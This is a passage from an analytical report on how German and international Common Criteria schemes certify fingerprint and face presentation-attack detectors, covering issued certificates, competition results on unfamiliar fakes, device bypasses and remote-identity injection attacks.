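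The 2021 profile's omission of vulnerability analysis is partly excusable because BSI wrote the profile for version 3.1 of Common Criteria, in which one assurance package applied to the entire target of evaluation. The 2022 edition introduced evaluations with different assurance levels for different parts of a product. A new German profile could therefore restore vulnerability analysis for the ordinary software, even if BSI still wanted to leave it out for fake detection.

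### Would any product pass?

BSI's stated reason, the "special character" of the technology, explains little. A more convincing reason is that some fake will nearly always get past detection, so an honest vulnerability analysis would fail every product.

Under the fingerprint bands, a product fails AVA_VAN.2 if any working attack scores below 20. A published recipe gets points only for the difficulty of repeating it. To reach 20, repeating it would have to be about as hard as a task that takes an expert with specialised equipment and a moderate window of opportunity more than a month for each victim (7 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 21). Fake fingers are much easier than that, and BSI itself calls them a well-known and easy kind of attack. To pass, a detector would therefore have to stop practically every published recipe and most of the ones that the evaluator could invent in a few weeks.

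BSI seems to expect that detectors will fall short. It added the component on fixing flaws because it assumes people will find flaws in biometric systems after certification and that developers will have to deal with them.

However, whether every product would fail depends on how strictly the evaluator defines a working attack. Almost any detector will fail if two successes in any number of attempts are enough, but it might not fail under a pass rate like the phone module's. Detectors also improve. The claim is a reasonable guess about cheap fingerprint sensors in 2010, but it is weaker as a general rule about every biometric product since.

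The obvious objection is that the resulting certificate covers function, not security. A firewall that blocks every listed attack but lets in an unlisted one has failed, and so has a detector of fake biometrics that does the same. Without the search for new attacks, the evaluation doesn't show whether the product can resist attacks that aren't on the list, which is what most buyers of a security product want to know.

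The objection is especially serious for learned components. The vendor names the species in the security target, so it can make thousands of fakes to those recipes and train the detector on them. The detector may then do very well in the laboratory without learning anything that would help it recognise a new material. Hand-written checks can have the same weakness, but training makes it easy to fit a product to a known test. An evaluator who only follows the list might miss this weakness, which inventing new fakes would reveal.

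BSI could reply that a functional baseline is still useful. Some detectors barely work, and testing them with silicone and gelatine fakes would expose this. A buyer with a guarded entrance may only need to stop casual cheating, and would otherwise have to rely on the vendor's advertising. Certification also gives the buyer a fixed product version, a manual that somebody has checked, and a developer with a procedure for fixing flaws, none of which a certificate would provide if no product could earn it.

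This reply is convincing as long as buyers understand what they are getting. BSI is open about the limits in the profile itself, but a customer who sees only a Common Criteria certificate could easily miss them. The package doesn't carry an EAL label, and the certificate for the 2010 profile lists only what the package includes, so a reader would have to know that AVA_VAN usually belongs on the list to notice the gap. A plain sentence on the front page saying that nobody had looked for new attacks would remove most of the problem.

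### The international module's higher levels

BIO-iTC is moving in the opposite direction by adding vulnerability analysis at levels 2 and 3 in draft 2.1 of its phone module. It associates both levels with security-sensitive services such as payments and banking. The stricter annexes also require fake detection at enrolment to meet the same level as at verification. If a phone's fingerprint reader meets level 2 and its face unlock doesn't, the security target has to list them separately.

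The draft's levels look stricter than their names suggest. Level 2 goes with AVA_VAN.2, but the draft expects products at that level to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, which is enough to meet AVA_VAN.3 in the fingerprint guidance. Level 3 covers attacks that the draft rates "Medium", which seems to correspond to Moderate. The draft also changes the attack-potential table, so the bands may not mean quite the same thing in both documents.

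It is less clear how much the evaluator has to search for new attacks. BIO-iTC defines the attacks for both levels as toolbox recipes, and excludes bypass and injection attacks. Level 2 therefore raises the difficulty mainly by giving the evaluator a list of harder attacks. The existing module lets evaluators refine fakes for up to a week, and keeping that stage would preserve some room for invention. But a vendor could still train its detector on the test, even if the list of fixed recipes were longer.

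Part of a recipe's score comes from the effort of devising it, so a level 3 recipe would become an easier attack as soon as BIO-iTC published it. BIO-iTC could restrict access to the recipes, but then buyers couldn't check what the laboratory tried. Or it could choose recipes that are hard to repeat even with full instructions, such as those for masks that require a detailed scan of the victim.

The 7% limit on successful fakes is also generous for services that handle money. In the draft, the vendor's choice between a false match rate and a false accept rate determines whether the laboratory counts single attempts or complete transactions when it tests fakes. If it counts single attempts, a fake at the limit, which succeeds 7% of the time, would have about a 30% chance of opening a phone that allows five attempts, assuming that attempts are independent (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30). A traditional vulnerability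 analysis would treat that as a working attack.

The two-stage approach in ISO/IEC 19989-3 is better in principle, because it keeps both the functional baseline that BSI values and the search that BSI removed. The standard is under periodic review, which can end in confirmation, revision or withdrawal. A revision would be most useful if it specified how often a fake has to succeed before it counts as a working attack, since BSI's profile, the payment card guidelines and the phone module either have no such threshold or set different ones.

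## What issued certificates show

BSI left vulnerability analysis out of its 2010 profile for fake-finger detectors, but vendors have still used the profile to obtain at least five certificates, all from BSI. Each comes with a public certification report, in which BSI summarises the laboratory's work, and a security target from the vendor.

These documents are a better guide to what happened than the publicity around them. BSI's certification report for the first of the products describes a functional test against known kinds of fake, with no required search for new ones. When the product got its certificate, O'Neill (2013) reported in the trade press that it had gone through "rigorous testing and analysis" to meet the industry's highest standards, and that customers used it for border control and cash withdrawals.

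### The first certified fake-finger detector

The product was the MorphoSmart Optic 301, an optical fingerprint reader from the French company Safran Morpho. It can enrol people, verify them, and identify a person among up to 5,000 stored users, but BSI (2013) certified none of those functions. The certificate, BSI-DSZ-CC-0790-2013 of 31 January 2013, covers the reader's ability to tell a real finger from a fake. It also covers the supporting functions of logging, wiping leftover data from memory and rejecting insecure settings. The matching software runs in the same device, but BSI classes it as not interfering with the certified functions.

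The reader's electrodes measure the finger's impedance, meaning how strongly the finger resists an alternating current, and software uses this measurement to decide whether the finger is real. TÜV Informationstechnik, which wrote the profile, evaluated the reader against the profile's reduced version of EAL 2.

Morpho first tested the detector with 142 fakes it had made from 13 materials, including Play-Doh, latex, candle wax, gelatine, wood glue, photocopies and potato, and presented each fake ten times. The laboratory then made another 51 fakes and presented them 535 times in total. For both sets of tests, BSI reports that "no fake finger was detected as a real finger in each attempt". BSI almost certainly means that no fake ever worked, although the literal wording rules out only a fake that worked every time. In its reports on later products, BSI wrote "in any attempt" in the same place.

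If so, the laboratory's 535 presentations give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate, assuming that all the fakes were equally good and the presentations were independent. That bound is too optimistic, because ten or so presentations of each fake aren't enough to rule out one that works a quarter of the time. If the laboratory used the same 13 materials and divided its presentations evenly among them, each material had about 41, and the upper bound for each would be about 7%.

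BSI published no figures for genuine fingers, so a reader that rejected one real finger in ten might not have stood out.

Apart from the tests with fakes, the laboratory repeated ten of Morpho's tests and devised four of its own, covering functions such as logging and settings.

The certificate applies only under fairly narrow conditions. The reader must run firmware version 11.00.m-c, and every command that uses fake detection must set the "Security Level" parameter to "High". If a programmer chooses any other value, the certificate does not apply, even though the hardware and firmware are the same. The certificate also depends on the usual assumptions about administrators, physical protection and malware. On delivery, an administrator must check the reader's serial number against a release sheet posted separately.

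According to BSI, the evaluation ended on 31 January 2013, the day it issued the certificate. BSI gives no start date, but Morpho had reached the eighth version of its security target by 12 September 2012, so the laboratory was probably at work by then and the evaluation probably took at least four and a half months. The certificate has no expiry date, but BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, to users who need up-to-date results.

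### Government purchasing and the ten-finger scanner

In Germany, government purchasing gives vendors a reason to pay for an evaluation like this. *First tenprint scanner to receive BSI security certification*, an announcement by the Hamburg scanner maker DERMALOG, describes a BSI standard for fingerprint scanners in all government applications. The company says that devices that capture one or two fingerprints have had to reject fakes automatically since 2018. BSI later extended the standard to "4-4-2" scanners, which capture four fingers of each hand and then both thumbs. DERMALOG says its LF10 was the first such scanner to be certified.

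DERMALOG benefits from the rule and may describe it more broadly than the official text does. But the timing is plausible, because two of its smaller readers, the ZF1 and F1, received a certificate in August 2018.

Governments take many fingerprints at staffed counters, where an official may notice someone wearing a rubber finger. A purely functional certificate is therefore more useful there than at an unattended gate.

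The LF10 takes several images of a finger while lighting it with near-infrared, red and green diodes. According to DERMALOG's security target, software turns these images into a score between 0 (fake) and 100 (genuine) and compares it with a threshold. When several fingers are on the glass, the software checks each one separately and reports an attack if any looks fake. Enrolment and recognition are outside the target of evaluation.

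BSI (2020) first certified the LF10 in March 2020. Three years later, BSI (2023) certified it again with a second hardware variant and what it calls "minor software improvements". The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated it both times.

| Certificate | Developer's fakes | Developer's presentations | Laboratory's fakes | Laboratory's presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoSmart Optic 301, 2013 | 142 | 1,420 | 51 | 535 |
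| LF10, 2020 | 145 | at least 2,900 | 65 | more than 1,350 |
| LF10, 2023 | 208 | at least 2,080 | 56 for each of two modes | more than 1,900 |

The developers' tests included at least 6,400 presentations of fakes in total, and apparently none succeeded. A perfect record is surprising for a detector that works statistically. The products may be very good at recognising the listed fakes. They may also reject many genuine fingers, but readers can't check this from BSI's reports, because the two on the LF10 don't give figures for genuine fingers.

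Selection probably plays a part too. BSI's reports cover only tests of the final version. If an earlier version had accepted a gelatine finger, the developers could have adjusted the product and tried again without the public hearing about it.

BSI is vaguer about the laboratory's own fakes. Both LF10 reports state that the scanner passed, but not how many fakes succeeded. The profile doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a buyer can't tell whether the scanner passed because no fakes succeeded or because only a few did.

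The laboratory also split its 2023 presentations between two hardware variants, each tested in two operating modes. If it used all 56 fakes for a mode on both variants, it presented each fake only eight or nine times on each variant.

### An ageing list of fakes

DERMALOG and the laboratory both made their fakes using a BSI toolbox dated February 2017, and the laboratory followed guidance from December 2009. The laboratory used the same editions in both evaluations. The toolbox will be 11 years old when the second certificate expires in March 2028.

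This largely defeats the purpose of an expiry date. BSI limits LF10 certificates to five years so that nobody relies on them indefinitely while attack methods improve. Retesting the scanner shows that the new software still detects the old fakes, but not much about fakes invented since 2017, unless the laboratory happened to go beyond the toolbox.

The toolbox has also become harder to check. BSI lists it as confidential in the 2023 report, but not in the 2020 one. Unlike the Morpho report, neither names the materials. DERMALOG's security target adopts the profile's policy that the scanner must detect every fake in the toolbox, so a buyer who can't read the toolbox can't find out exactly what the company is claiming.

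Secrecy keeps the list from attackers, but not from the vendor, who could fit the detector to it.

### Settings inside and outside the certificate

A certified product can accept settings that its certificate doesn't cover, as the LF10's threshold shows. The profile requires the software to accept only secure values, and DERMALOG chose to accept any threshold from 25 to 75. But in its security target, DERMALOG tells customers to use only 50, because the laboratory tested the detector at no other value. At a threshold of 25, the scanner would accept fakes that score above 25 and up to 50, which it rejects at the certified setting. The laboratory has published nothing about how many such fakes there are.

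The threshold is in an ordinary configuration file on the customer's computer. The scanner's software rejects values outside the allowed range, but the computer has to stop unauthorised people from editing the file.

Other settings can take the scanner outside its certificate as well:

- Its mode for rolled fingerprints doesn't enforce fake detection, because DERMALOG designed that mode for supervised use.
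- Two of its five logging levels leave out events that the profile requires.
- The 2020 certificate covers only operating mode 0, while the 2023 certificate covers only modes 1 and 3. A customer who installs the newer software and keeps the old mode is therefore using an uncertified configuration.

The scanner returns its score along with the yes-or-no decision. BSI's profile allows this but warns that an attacker could use the score to improve a fake. DERMALOG makes the application that uses the scanner responsible for hiding the score. This is a reasonable division of work for a component, but the security of the finished system then depends on application code that the laboratory did not evaluate.

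DERMALOG, as the certificate's owner, must also tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else discovers. When it advertises the certificate, it must refer to the certification report and give customers the report, the security target and the manuals. If DERMALOG releases an update that BSI hasn't certified, BSI advises customers to ask for a re-certification and decide in the meantime whether to install it.

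### How long the evaluations took

The laboratory finished its evaluation for the first LF10 certificate on 27 February 2020, and BSI issued the certificate 19 days later. For the second, the laboratory finished on 20 December 2022, and BSI issued the certificate about ten weeks later. BSI gives no start date for either evaluation.

The public database sec-certs, which automatically extracts information from certification documents, has a record for the ZF1 and F1 that mentions a confidential DERMALOG document from July 2018 whose title also names the LF10. BSI gave the two certifications consecutive numbers, 1042 for the LF10 and 1043 for the smaller readers, so they may well have started at about the same time. If so, the LF10 took at least a year and a half longer to certify.

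This is slow compared with how often developers can change software. The second evaluation was probably quicker, because the laboratory reused results from the first and concentrated on the changes, although it repeated the tests with fakes on both hardware variants.

### Counting the certificates

The five certificates cover three product lines from two vendors:

| Product | Certificate | Valid from | Valid until |
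|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho MorphoSmart Optic 301 | BSI-DSZ-CC-0790-2013 | 31 January 2013 | no date set |
| DERMALOG ZF1/F1 | BSI-DSZ-CC-1043-2018 | 20 August 2018 | 20 August 2023 |
| DERMALOG LF10 | BSI-DSZ-CC-1042-2020 | 17 March 2020 | 16 March 2025 |
| DERMALOG LF10 | BSI-DSZ-CC-1042-V2-2023 | 3 March 2023 | 2 March 2028 |
| DERMALOG ZF1/F1 | BSI-DSZ-CC-1043-V2-2023 | 2023 | 20 December 2028 |

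All five certificates cover only PAD, not recognition. BSI's profile excludes the recognition system's error rates from its scope. Two of the certificates have expired. Sec-certs also lists a successor certificate for the ZF1 and F1. If BSI gave it the usual five years, it probably didn't start until December 2023, which would have left the readers without a valid certificate for four months.

Five is a minimum for biometric products as a whole, and the public lists make a full count difficult. sec-certs files BSI's profile under "Biometric Systems and Devices" but the 2018 certificate under "Other Devices and Systems", so counting only the biometric category would miss a fingerprint product. Searching by profile works better, although it misses products that claim a different profile or none. Updates can also inflate the total. For example, sec-certs lists a maintenance record for the first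 LF10 certificate, which extends that certificate and shouldn't count as another one.

The five certificates are less independent than they appear, because TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated every product using a profile it had written itself, and BSI was the certifier each time. Nils Tekampe, who edited BSI's 2021 profile, also co-wrote the LF10's security target. Such overlaps are normal in a small specialist field, and evaluations benefit from a laboratory that understands fake fingers. Still, the certificates mostly reflect one small group's view of how such products should be tested, and they can't show whether a second laboratory would have reached the same verdicts.

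Issued certificates also don't show how hard the test is to pass. BSI's list of certified products leaves out products that failed or that vendors withdrew. If 20 vendors had applied and two had passed, the list would look the same as if only two had applied and both had passed.

The certificates from 2023 still use the 2010 profile, although BSI's newer profile would have let DERMALOG claim verification and PAD together. Keeping the old profile made it easier to reuse earlier results, and the company did not have to commit to recognition error rates.

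### Phones and face recognition

None of the five products is a phone, and none recognises faces. Phones are instead certified under the mobile device profile and BIO-iTC's PP-Module. Their vendors have to state maximum error rates for recognition in the security target, information that is missing from the German records.

Under version 1.1 of the module, the evaluator has little direct contact with the model, because the error rates come from the developer's own report. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is optional in that version, so a phone's certificate may cover recognition alone, and the security target is the first document to check. The scanners' certificates cover PAD but not recognition.

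Certifying a face recogniser in its own right would test more directly whether a laboratory can certify a learned component, because the recogniser's feature extractor would almost certainly be a neural network. The fingerprint certificates are no substitute, because they include no false match rate, test crew or comparison of demographic groups.

### Whether anyone examined the algorithm

The certified detectors may not use machine learning. Morpho's software could compare a finger's impedance with fixed limits that an engineer worked out by hand, or it could use a trained classifier, and BSI's report is consistent with either. The LF10 is more likely to use machine learning, because turning a set of images into a score is a typical job for a trained model. But DERMALOG describes only "a dedicated set of algorithms" in software libraries written in C++, and doesn't mention a model or training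 data.

The assurance package allowed the vendors to leave this out. It includes ADV_TDS.1, a basic description of the design, but not ADV_IMP.1, under which the developer supplies source code. The standard packages include source code only from EAL 4 upwards, and source code would reveal little about a neural network anyway. The catalogue of assurance components that BSI reprints in the Morpho report covers subjects such as design, manuals, delivery, development tools and testing, but no component is specifically about training data.

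The laboratory therefore had to examine the detector's behaviour and a fairly shallow description of its structure. BSI's summary for the LF10 divides the product into four parts. One detects fakes by analysing fingerprint images and returning the likelihood that they show an attack, and another applies the threshold. BSI's public reports mention no examination of a model or its training data, although the full technical reports are confidential and an evaluator may look further than the package requires.

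BSI could defend this approach. A customer wants a scanner that rejects fake fingers, and has little reason to care whether an engineer wrote the detection rule or training produced it. A certification body also benefits from being able to use the same evaluation procedure for both kinds of detector.

Generalising from the tests is difficult. An evaluator can sometimes read a rule written by engineers and predict how it will treat a material that nobody has tried. For instance, a fixed impedance limit will accept anything whose impedance is within it. A trained classifier gives the evaluator much less to reason from, so nearly all the evidence comes from tests with known fakes. For the LF10, that evidence is a few thousand presentations of fakes from a 2017 list, at a single threshold.

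Between the LF10's certification and re-certification, its detection software moved from version 1.3.3.1925 to version 1.6.8.2227. DERMALOG may have fixed a few bugs or trained a new detector from scratch. BSI's phrase "minor software improvements" suggests bug fixes, but BSI doesn't specify in its report what changed in the detector. The laboratory's new tests with fakes are the main protection against a change for the worse, and they would be the same in either case.

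BSI has certified complete scanners that may contain a learned component, each in an exact software version. On the public evidence, it has not certified a learned component as such, because neither the security requirements nor the evaluation distinguished learned components from ordinary code.

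## Attacks by outside researchers and criminals

The laboratory used fakes from a 2017 toolbox for both of the LF10 scanner's certificates, so the results are weak evidence about attacks invented since then. Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing evidence by testing detectors on fakes that were not in the detectors' training data. Criminals also try new attacks, and they can bypass the sensor when they target remote identity checks.

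### New fakes on the LF10

The LF10 is one of the scanners in LivDet, a fingerprint competition that the University of Cagliari in Italy has organised every two years since 2009. Developers submit fake-finger detectors, and the organisers run them on stored images of real and fake fingers. According to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022), the 2015 tests were the first to include fake-finger materials unknown to the contestants. Since 2017, the organisers have used entirely different materials for training and testing.

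The 2021 results are old, but they are unusually close to an outside check of a certified product. In *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) gave contestants LF10 images of real fingers from 25 people and of fakes in two materials. They then tested the detectors on 41 other people, using 2,050 images of real fingers and 2,460 images of fakes made in two new materials with the help of the fingers' owners. Another 2,460 images showed fakes in the same two materials, which the organisers made by copying prints that people had left on a phone screen.

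| Entry | Real fingers rejected | Conventional fakes missed | Phone-screen fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERMALOG, first entry | 1.2% | 0.28% | 31.6% |
| DERMALOG, second entry | 1.5% | 0.18% | 59.1% |
| Megvii, larger entry | 0.2% | 0.04% | 28.7% |
| PADUnk, with hand-designed features | 2.7% | 4.8% | 24.7% |

Even the best of the 23 algorithms missed nearly a quarter of the phone-screen fakes. The scanner and materials were the same as before, so the main change was how the organisers had obtained the print. A laboratory that tested only with conventional fakes would have had good reason to pass DERMALOG's entries.

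DERMALOG, which makes the LF10, had trained its entries on additional data. Biometric Update's *Dermalog claims win in LivDet fingerprint biometrics anti-spoofing competition* reports that the company took first and second place in the challenge for complete systems, which combine a detector with a matcher. The matcher stopped some of the fakes that the detector missed, but the two systems still accepted 24% and 34% of the phone-screen fakes as the victim, above the 15% maximum in the international module for phones.

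New fakes are sometimes easier to detect, though. On the competition's other scanner, made by Green Bit, DERMALOG's first entry missed 25% of the conventional fakes but only 3% of the phone-screen ones, the opposite of what the LF10 results would suggest. Casula and colleagues thought that hand-designed features generalised better, particularly to the phone-screen fakes on the LF10, but another entry that used such features missed 74% of those fakes.

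These results don't prove that the certified LF10 would accept a phone-screen fake. The competition detectors judged one stored image at a time, whereas the certified scanner takes several images under different lights. Its software may also have little in common with the company's entries, and the University of Cagliari doesn't present LivDet as an official system for certifying quality. Still, the same company's entries did almost perfectly on one set of fakes and poorly on another, with the same model of scanner. BSI's public reports on the LF10 can't rule out a similar gap, because the toolbox is about three years older than the published phone-screen technique.

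### Later fingerprint competitions

Detectors improved considerably over the next two years. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entry, from Peking University, missed only 0.64% of phone-screen fakes on the LF10, although the official training set again contained only conventional fakes. By then the organisers had published the technique, so contestants could prepare for it. The result is encouraging for a vendor who keeps up with research, but it doesn't show how well the same detector would work against the next technique.

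The 2023 edition also had a harder test, using two scanners that the organisers did not name. Contestants received 1,250 images of real fingers from each scanner, but no fakes. The organisers tested the 17 algorithms on 2,500 real images and 3,000 phone-screen fakes per scanner. On average, the algorithms missed 39.6% of the fakes on these scanners, compared with 14.9% on the two known scanners.

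That comparison overstates the effect of changing the scanner, because the tests on the known scanners also included conventional fakes. Results also varied widely between detectors. On one of the secret scanners, an entry from the University of Naples accepted every fake and every real finger, while an entry from Peking University missed less than 1% of the fakes and rejected about 6% of real fingers. A certifier who knew only that both detectors had worked reasonably well on the LF10 could not have predicted this difference.

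The winning entry's detector and matcher together rejected about 15% of genuine comparisons on the known scanners, three times the phone module's limit. The matcher caused nearly all of these rejections, since the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of real fingers on those scanners. Competition entries are research software, and a vendor would have to fix the matcher before selling the product.

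In the newest edition, the organisers provided no training data, so contestants had to choose and declare their own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports that some systems rejected most fakes only by also rejecting an extremely large share of genuine users. Others were fast and worked across scanners but offered limited resistance to attacks. By 2025, the best detectors could cope with some unfamiliar fakes, but a buyer still couldn't assume that a particular detector would.

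### Face detectors away from their training data

Research on faces has a similar problem. Developers usually train a detector on one public collection of videos and test it on people in the same collection. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) notes in its review of the field, as several other recent works do, that deep networks do well on such tests and much worse on other collections.

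Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, measured how much detectors' performance drops on datasets they weren't trained on. They took 24 large general-purpose image models, left them unchanged, and trained one small layer on top of each to separate real faces from fakes. They also trained two specialist detectors, DeepPixBiS and FSFM-FAS. They trained each detector on one of four widely used datasets and tested it on all four.

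In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used the same four collections but adapted the large model itself to the task. They also trained their detector, CP-JEPA, to predict hidden parts of the face from the visible parts. Each error rate below is the average of the share of fakes missed and the share of real faces rejected, a common academic measure, so guessing would score about 50%.

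| Detector | Collections used for training | Error on the same collection | Error on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | one | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS | one | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| InternViT-6B, best general model on its own collection | one | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CP-JEPA | one | – | 11.4% |
| CP-JEPA | three | – | 3.7% |

The specialised detectors did little better than guessing on collections they had not been trained on. When DeepPixBiS was trained on the Replay-Attack collection, its error rate was 0% on that collection's test videos and between 47% and 61% on the other three collections. All four consist mainly of the same kinds of attack, printed photos and faces replayed on screens. The cameras, lighting, printers and displays differed, and the detectors had apparently learned to recognise the ones in their training data.

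CP-JEPA's results show that this isn't inevitable. More varied training data greatly reduced the error, and adding a fourth, much larger collection reduced it further, to 2.35%. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the large gaps in their results to narrow training data and unadapted models, and describe their figures as a lower limit on what the models can do. The two groups prepared their images differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

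Certification removes some of this variation, because a certificate for a phone covers a particular camera and the detector doesn't have to work with any other. But the attacker still chooses the printer, the screen and, to some extent, the lighting. If a laboratory makes all its fakes with one printer, the detector may therefore perform much better in the test than it would against fakes from a criminal's printer.

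Yusuf and colleagues also left out one type of attack at a time during training and then tested the detector on it. The average error was 3.36%. This is closer to what a certifier wants to know, although an average can hide a higher error on the worst type.

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested five published detectors on nylon masks bought from an online shop, a kind of fake that was new to the detectors. The researchers filmed 100 people with an iPhone, then filmed 28 masks worn by people and mannequins, and ran the detectors on the images without any further training. The equal error rate, at which the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real faces it rejects, ranged from about 2% to 28%, depending on the detector and how the researchers presented the mask.

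Even the better results have limitations. Researchers find an equal error rate by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores, which a vendor can't do for a mask that nobody has made yet. The 51,218 attack images came from only 28 masks, so they provide much less independent evidence than images of 51,218 different masks would. Manasa and colleagues also didn't check whether a recognition system would match the masks to their victims, so a mask that the detector missed might not have unlocked anything.

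A detector's performance can depend heavily on its training data. Manasa and colleagues used four versions of one detector, trained on different combinations of public collections. With the threshold set to miss 5% of masks on mannequins' faces, the versions rejected 29% of real faces on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Some versions were therefore far better than others despite having the same design, so a certificate for one would be poor evidence about another.

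### Phones and laptops

The experiments so far concern the learned component. Researchers who attack whole devices often find it easier to defeat something else.

Two older experiments on Windows laptops show the contrast most clearly. In 2020, Paul Rascagneres and Vitor Ventura of Cisco Talos, a security research group, tried copied fingerprints on phones, laptops and other devices, making 20 attempts per device with their best copy. The copies worked about 80% of the time on average on the devices they opened, but they never opened the Windows laptops. Three years later, Jesse D'Aguanno and Timo Teräs of the security company Blackwing Intelligence got past the fingerprint login on three Windows laptops by attacking the communication between the sensor and the computer, without using a fake finger. Microsoft had designed a protocol to protect that link, but two of the three laptops weren't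 using it.

A better fake-finger detector would have made no difference to the second attack. The attack also lies outside BSI's profile, which assumes that the sensor can't be bypassed.

Attempt limits can fail independently of the matcher. In 2023, Yu Chen and Yiling He described BrutePrint, an attack on ten phones that combined flaws in how the phones counted failed attempts with weak protection of the sensor link. On every phone except the iPhones, it let them submit fingerprint images without the usual limit. This attack can defeat a matcher that has exactly the false match rate in its certificate, because even a low rate offers little protection against unlimited attempts.

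These results are old, and manufacturers can fix such flaws in an update, but more recent work has found the same kind of weakness elsewhere. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW showed that someone with administrator rights on a Windows computer could swap the stored biometric templates and log in with their own face. The face recogniser correctly matched the attacker's face to the attacker's own template. German profiles leave template storage to the surrounding system, so an evaluator testing only the recogniser would not have looked for this attack.

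One reproducible attack on a device is enough to show that a weakness exists. Such attacks can't show how common the weakness is, because researchers choose devices they expect to be interesting, publish few of their failures, and seldom test the exact version and configuration that a certificate covers.

### Synthetic faces in remote identity checks

When a bank opens an account remotely, it often asks the customer to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. Software compares the two and checks that the person is really there. The process depends on the customer's own phone or computer, which a criminal customer controls.

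When a phone is being unlocked, the usual attacker is a thief, and the isolated sensor path that the phone module requires protects the owner. A bank's app normally receives ordinary camera images from outside that path, and the bank has to guard against attacks by the phone's owner. A phone's certificate for face unlock is therefore no evidence that the bank's check is secure.

*Biometric data injection attack detection*, a January 2024 draft from the European standards body CEN, describes attacks that inject a genuine recording of the victim, a deepfake that puts the victim's face on the attacker, or a face that belongs to nobody. CEN considers these attacks easier on a computer, where software can pose as a webcam, than on a phone, where the attacker usually needs more expertise. The French, German and Spanish cybersecurity agencies and their EU counterpart, ENISA, have recognised the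 threat.

Much less information is available about actual fraud. By early 2024, Hong Kong's police had described a case in which criminals used eight lost identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and used deepfakes against face recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. These accounts are reliable evidence that criminals attempt such fraud, but they don't include the number of checks on honest users, failed attacks or unnoticed frauds, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

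iProov, a vendor of remote face checks, reported that injection attacks using swapped faces rose by 704% between the first and second halves of 2023. The percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks there were, since a rise from 10 to 80 would give roughly the same figure as a rise from 10,000 to 80,000. The company also sees only the attacks it detects on its own customers, so an increase could mean more crime, more customers or a better detector.

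All of these figures predate 2025 and are a poor guide to the current level of fraud. They also rarely separate injection from a deepfake played on a screen in front of the camera, which is a presentation attack. The difference matters for certification because better presentation attack detection might stop the deepfake on a screen but have no effect on injection.

### How laboratories test for injection

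ISO/IEC 30107 describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but its tests cover only the first, the sensor. A draft specification from CEN, the European standards body, covers the second, between the sensor and the feature extractor. CEN published the final version, CEN/TS 18099, in late 2024, and some of its details may differ from the draft.

CEN assumes that an application can't be certain its data came from the trusted sensor, so it recommends combining two kinds of defence. The first is meant to stop the injection, for example by detecting a virtual camera or a modified phone, or by encrypting and signing the data. The second checks for signs that the face is false, or gives the user an unpredictable instruction.

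Unpredictable requests work best against recordings. If a system asks users to turn their head either left then right, or right then left, an attacker with one prepared video has a 50% chance of matching the request. With 100 equally likely sequences, the chance falls to 1%. CEN wants the bank's server to choose the sequence so that the attacker's device can't change it.

An attacker using a live deepfake can follow any instruction, however, so the system has to detect flaws in the image. CEN expected live deepfakes to contain many flaws, but face-swapping software has improved since January 2024. A detector trained to find the flaws of older software has the same difficulty with newer deepfakes as a fingerprint detector has with a new kind of fake.

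The draft sets out three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | none, only a statement of conformity | self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | at least 10 attack types and 2 injection methods | 25 days |
| High | at least 10 attack types and 2 injection methods | at least 30 days |

An attack type is a particular combination of injection method and false sample. At the upper two levels, the evaluator must include some attacks that aren't listed in the security target. This requirement restores part of the open-ended search that BSI removed from its profiles and makes it harder for a vendor to train only for the test.

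The rule for success is also stricter than the phone module's because it has no 15% allowance. An evaluator identifies a vulnerability by making an attack work once, and shows that an attacker can exploit it by making the attack work again. The evaluator then scores the attack's difficulty and disregards the attack if it is beyond the level of the evaluation. The score includes how hard it is to obtain the victim's face or voice, a step that has no separate row in the older fingerprint table. A face is usually easy to obtain because many people post photos of themselves on social media.

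The laboratory also has to test genuine users. CEN suggests failing a product that rejects too many of them, and gives 15% as an example. That seems high for a bank, which would lose many honest customers, but the security target can set a lower figure.

Under one rule, an evaluator who can't inject anything in the time available doesn't have to create any false faces. A product could therefore pass because it blocked two injection methods, without anyone testing whether its learned component can recognise a deepfake. This is a reasonable way to judge the whole product at the time of the evaluation. The pass is much less reassuring if a criminal later finds a third method, because the bank would depend on a detector that the laboratory never tested.

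The draft's scope has other gaps. It requires cryptographic protection for the channel but excludes evaluation of how well the developer implemented it. It also excludes presentation attacks and recommends a separate ISO/IEC 30107-3 test for complete systems. A bank would therefore need several results and would have to check that they all apply to the same version of the product.

CEN's *European requirements for biometric products Part 5* (2024), a draft for face recognition, combines some of these tests. It lists injection alongside photos, videos, masks and make-up, and includes it in the requirements for identity checks by video call. The planned requirements for automated border gates include tests with masks and make-up but not injection, presumably because the border authority controls the camera.

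ISO/IEC is developing an international counterpart, numbered 25456, from a proposal by AFNOR. AFNOR also runs the secretariat of the European committee, so the two documents will probably share much of their approach. An international standard would let laboratories outside Europe test for injection attacks in a similar way. Even then, a certificate for a sensor or a phone would cover a bank's app only if the app was part of the target of evaluation.

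## Certificates for systems that are retrained

A Common Criteria certificate covers one exact version of a product, but vendors keep releasing new versions. Certification bodies have long had rules about which changes to ordinary software need fresh testing. Those rules are harder to apply to a learned component, because retraining can change every weight in a model without changing its code.

### Maintenance and re-evaluation

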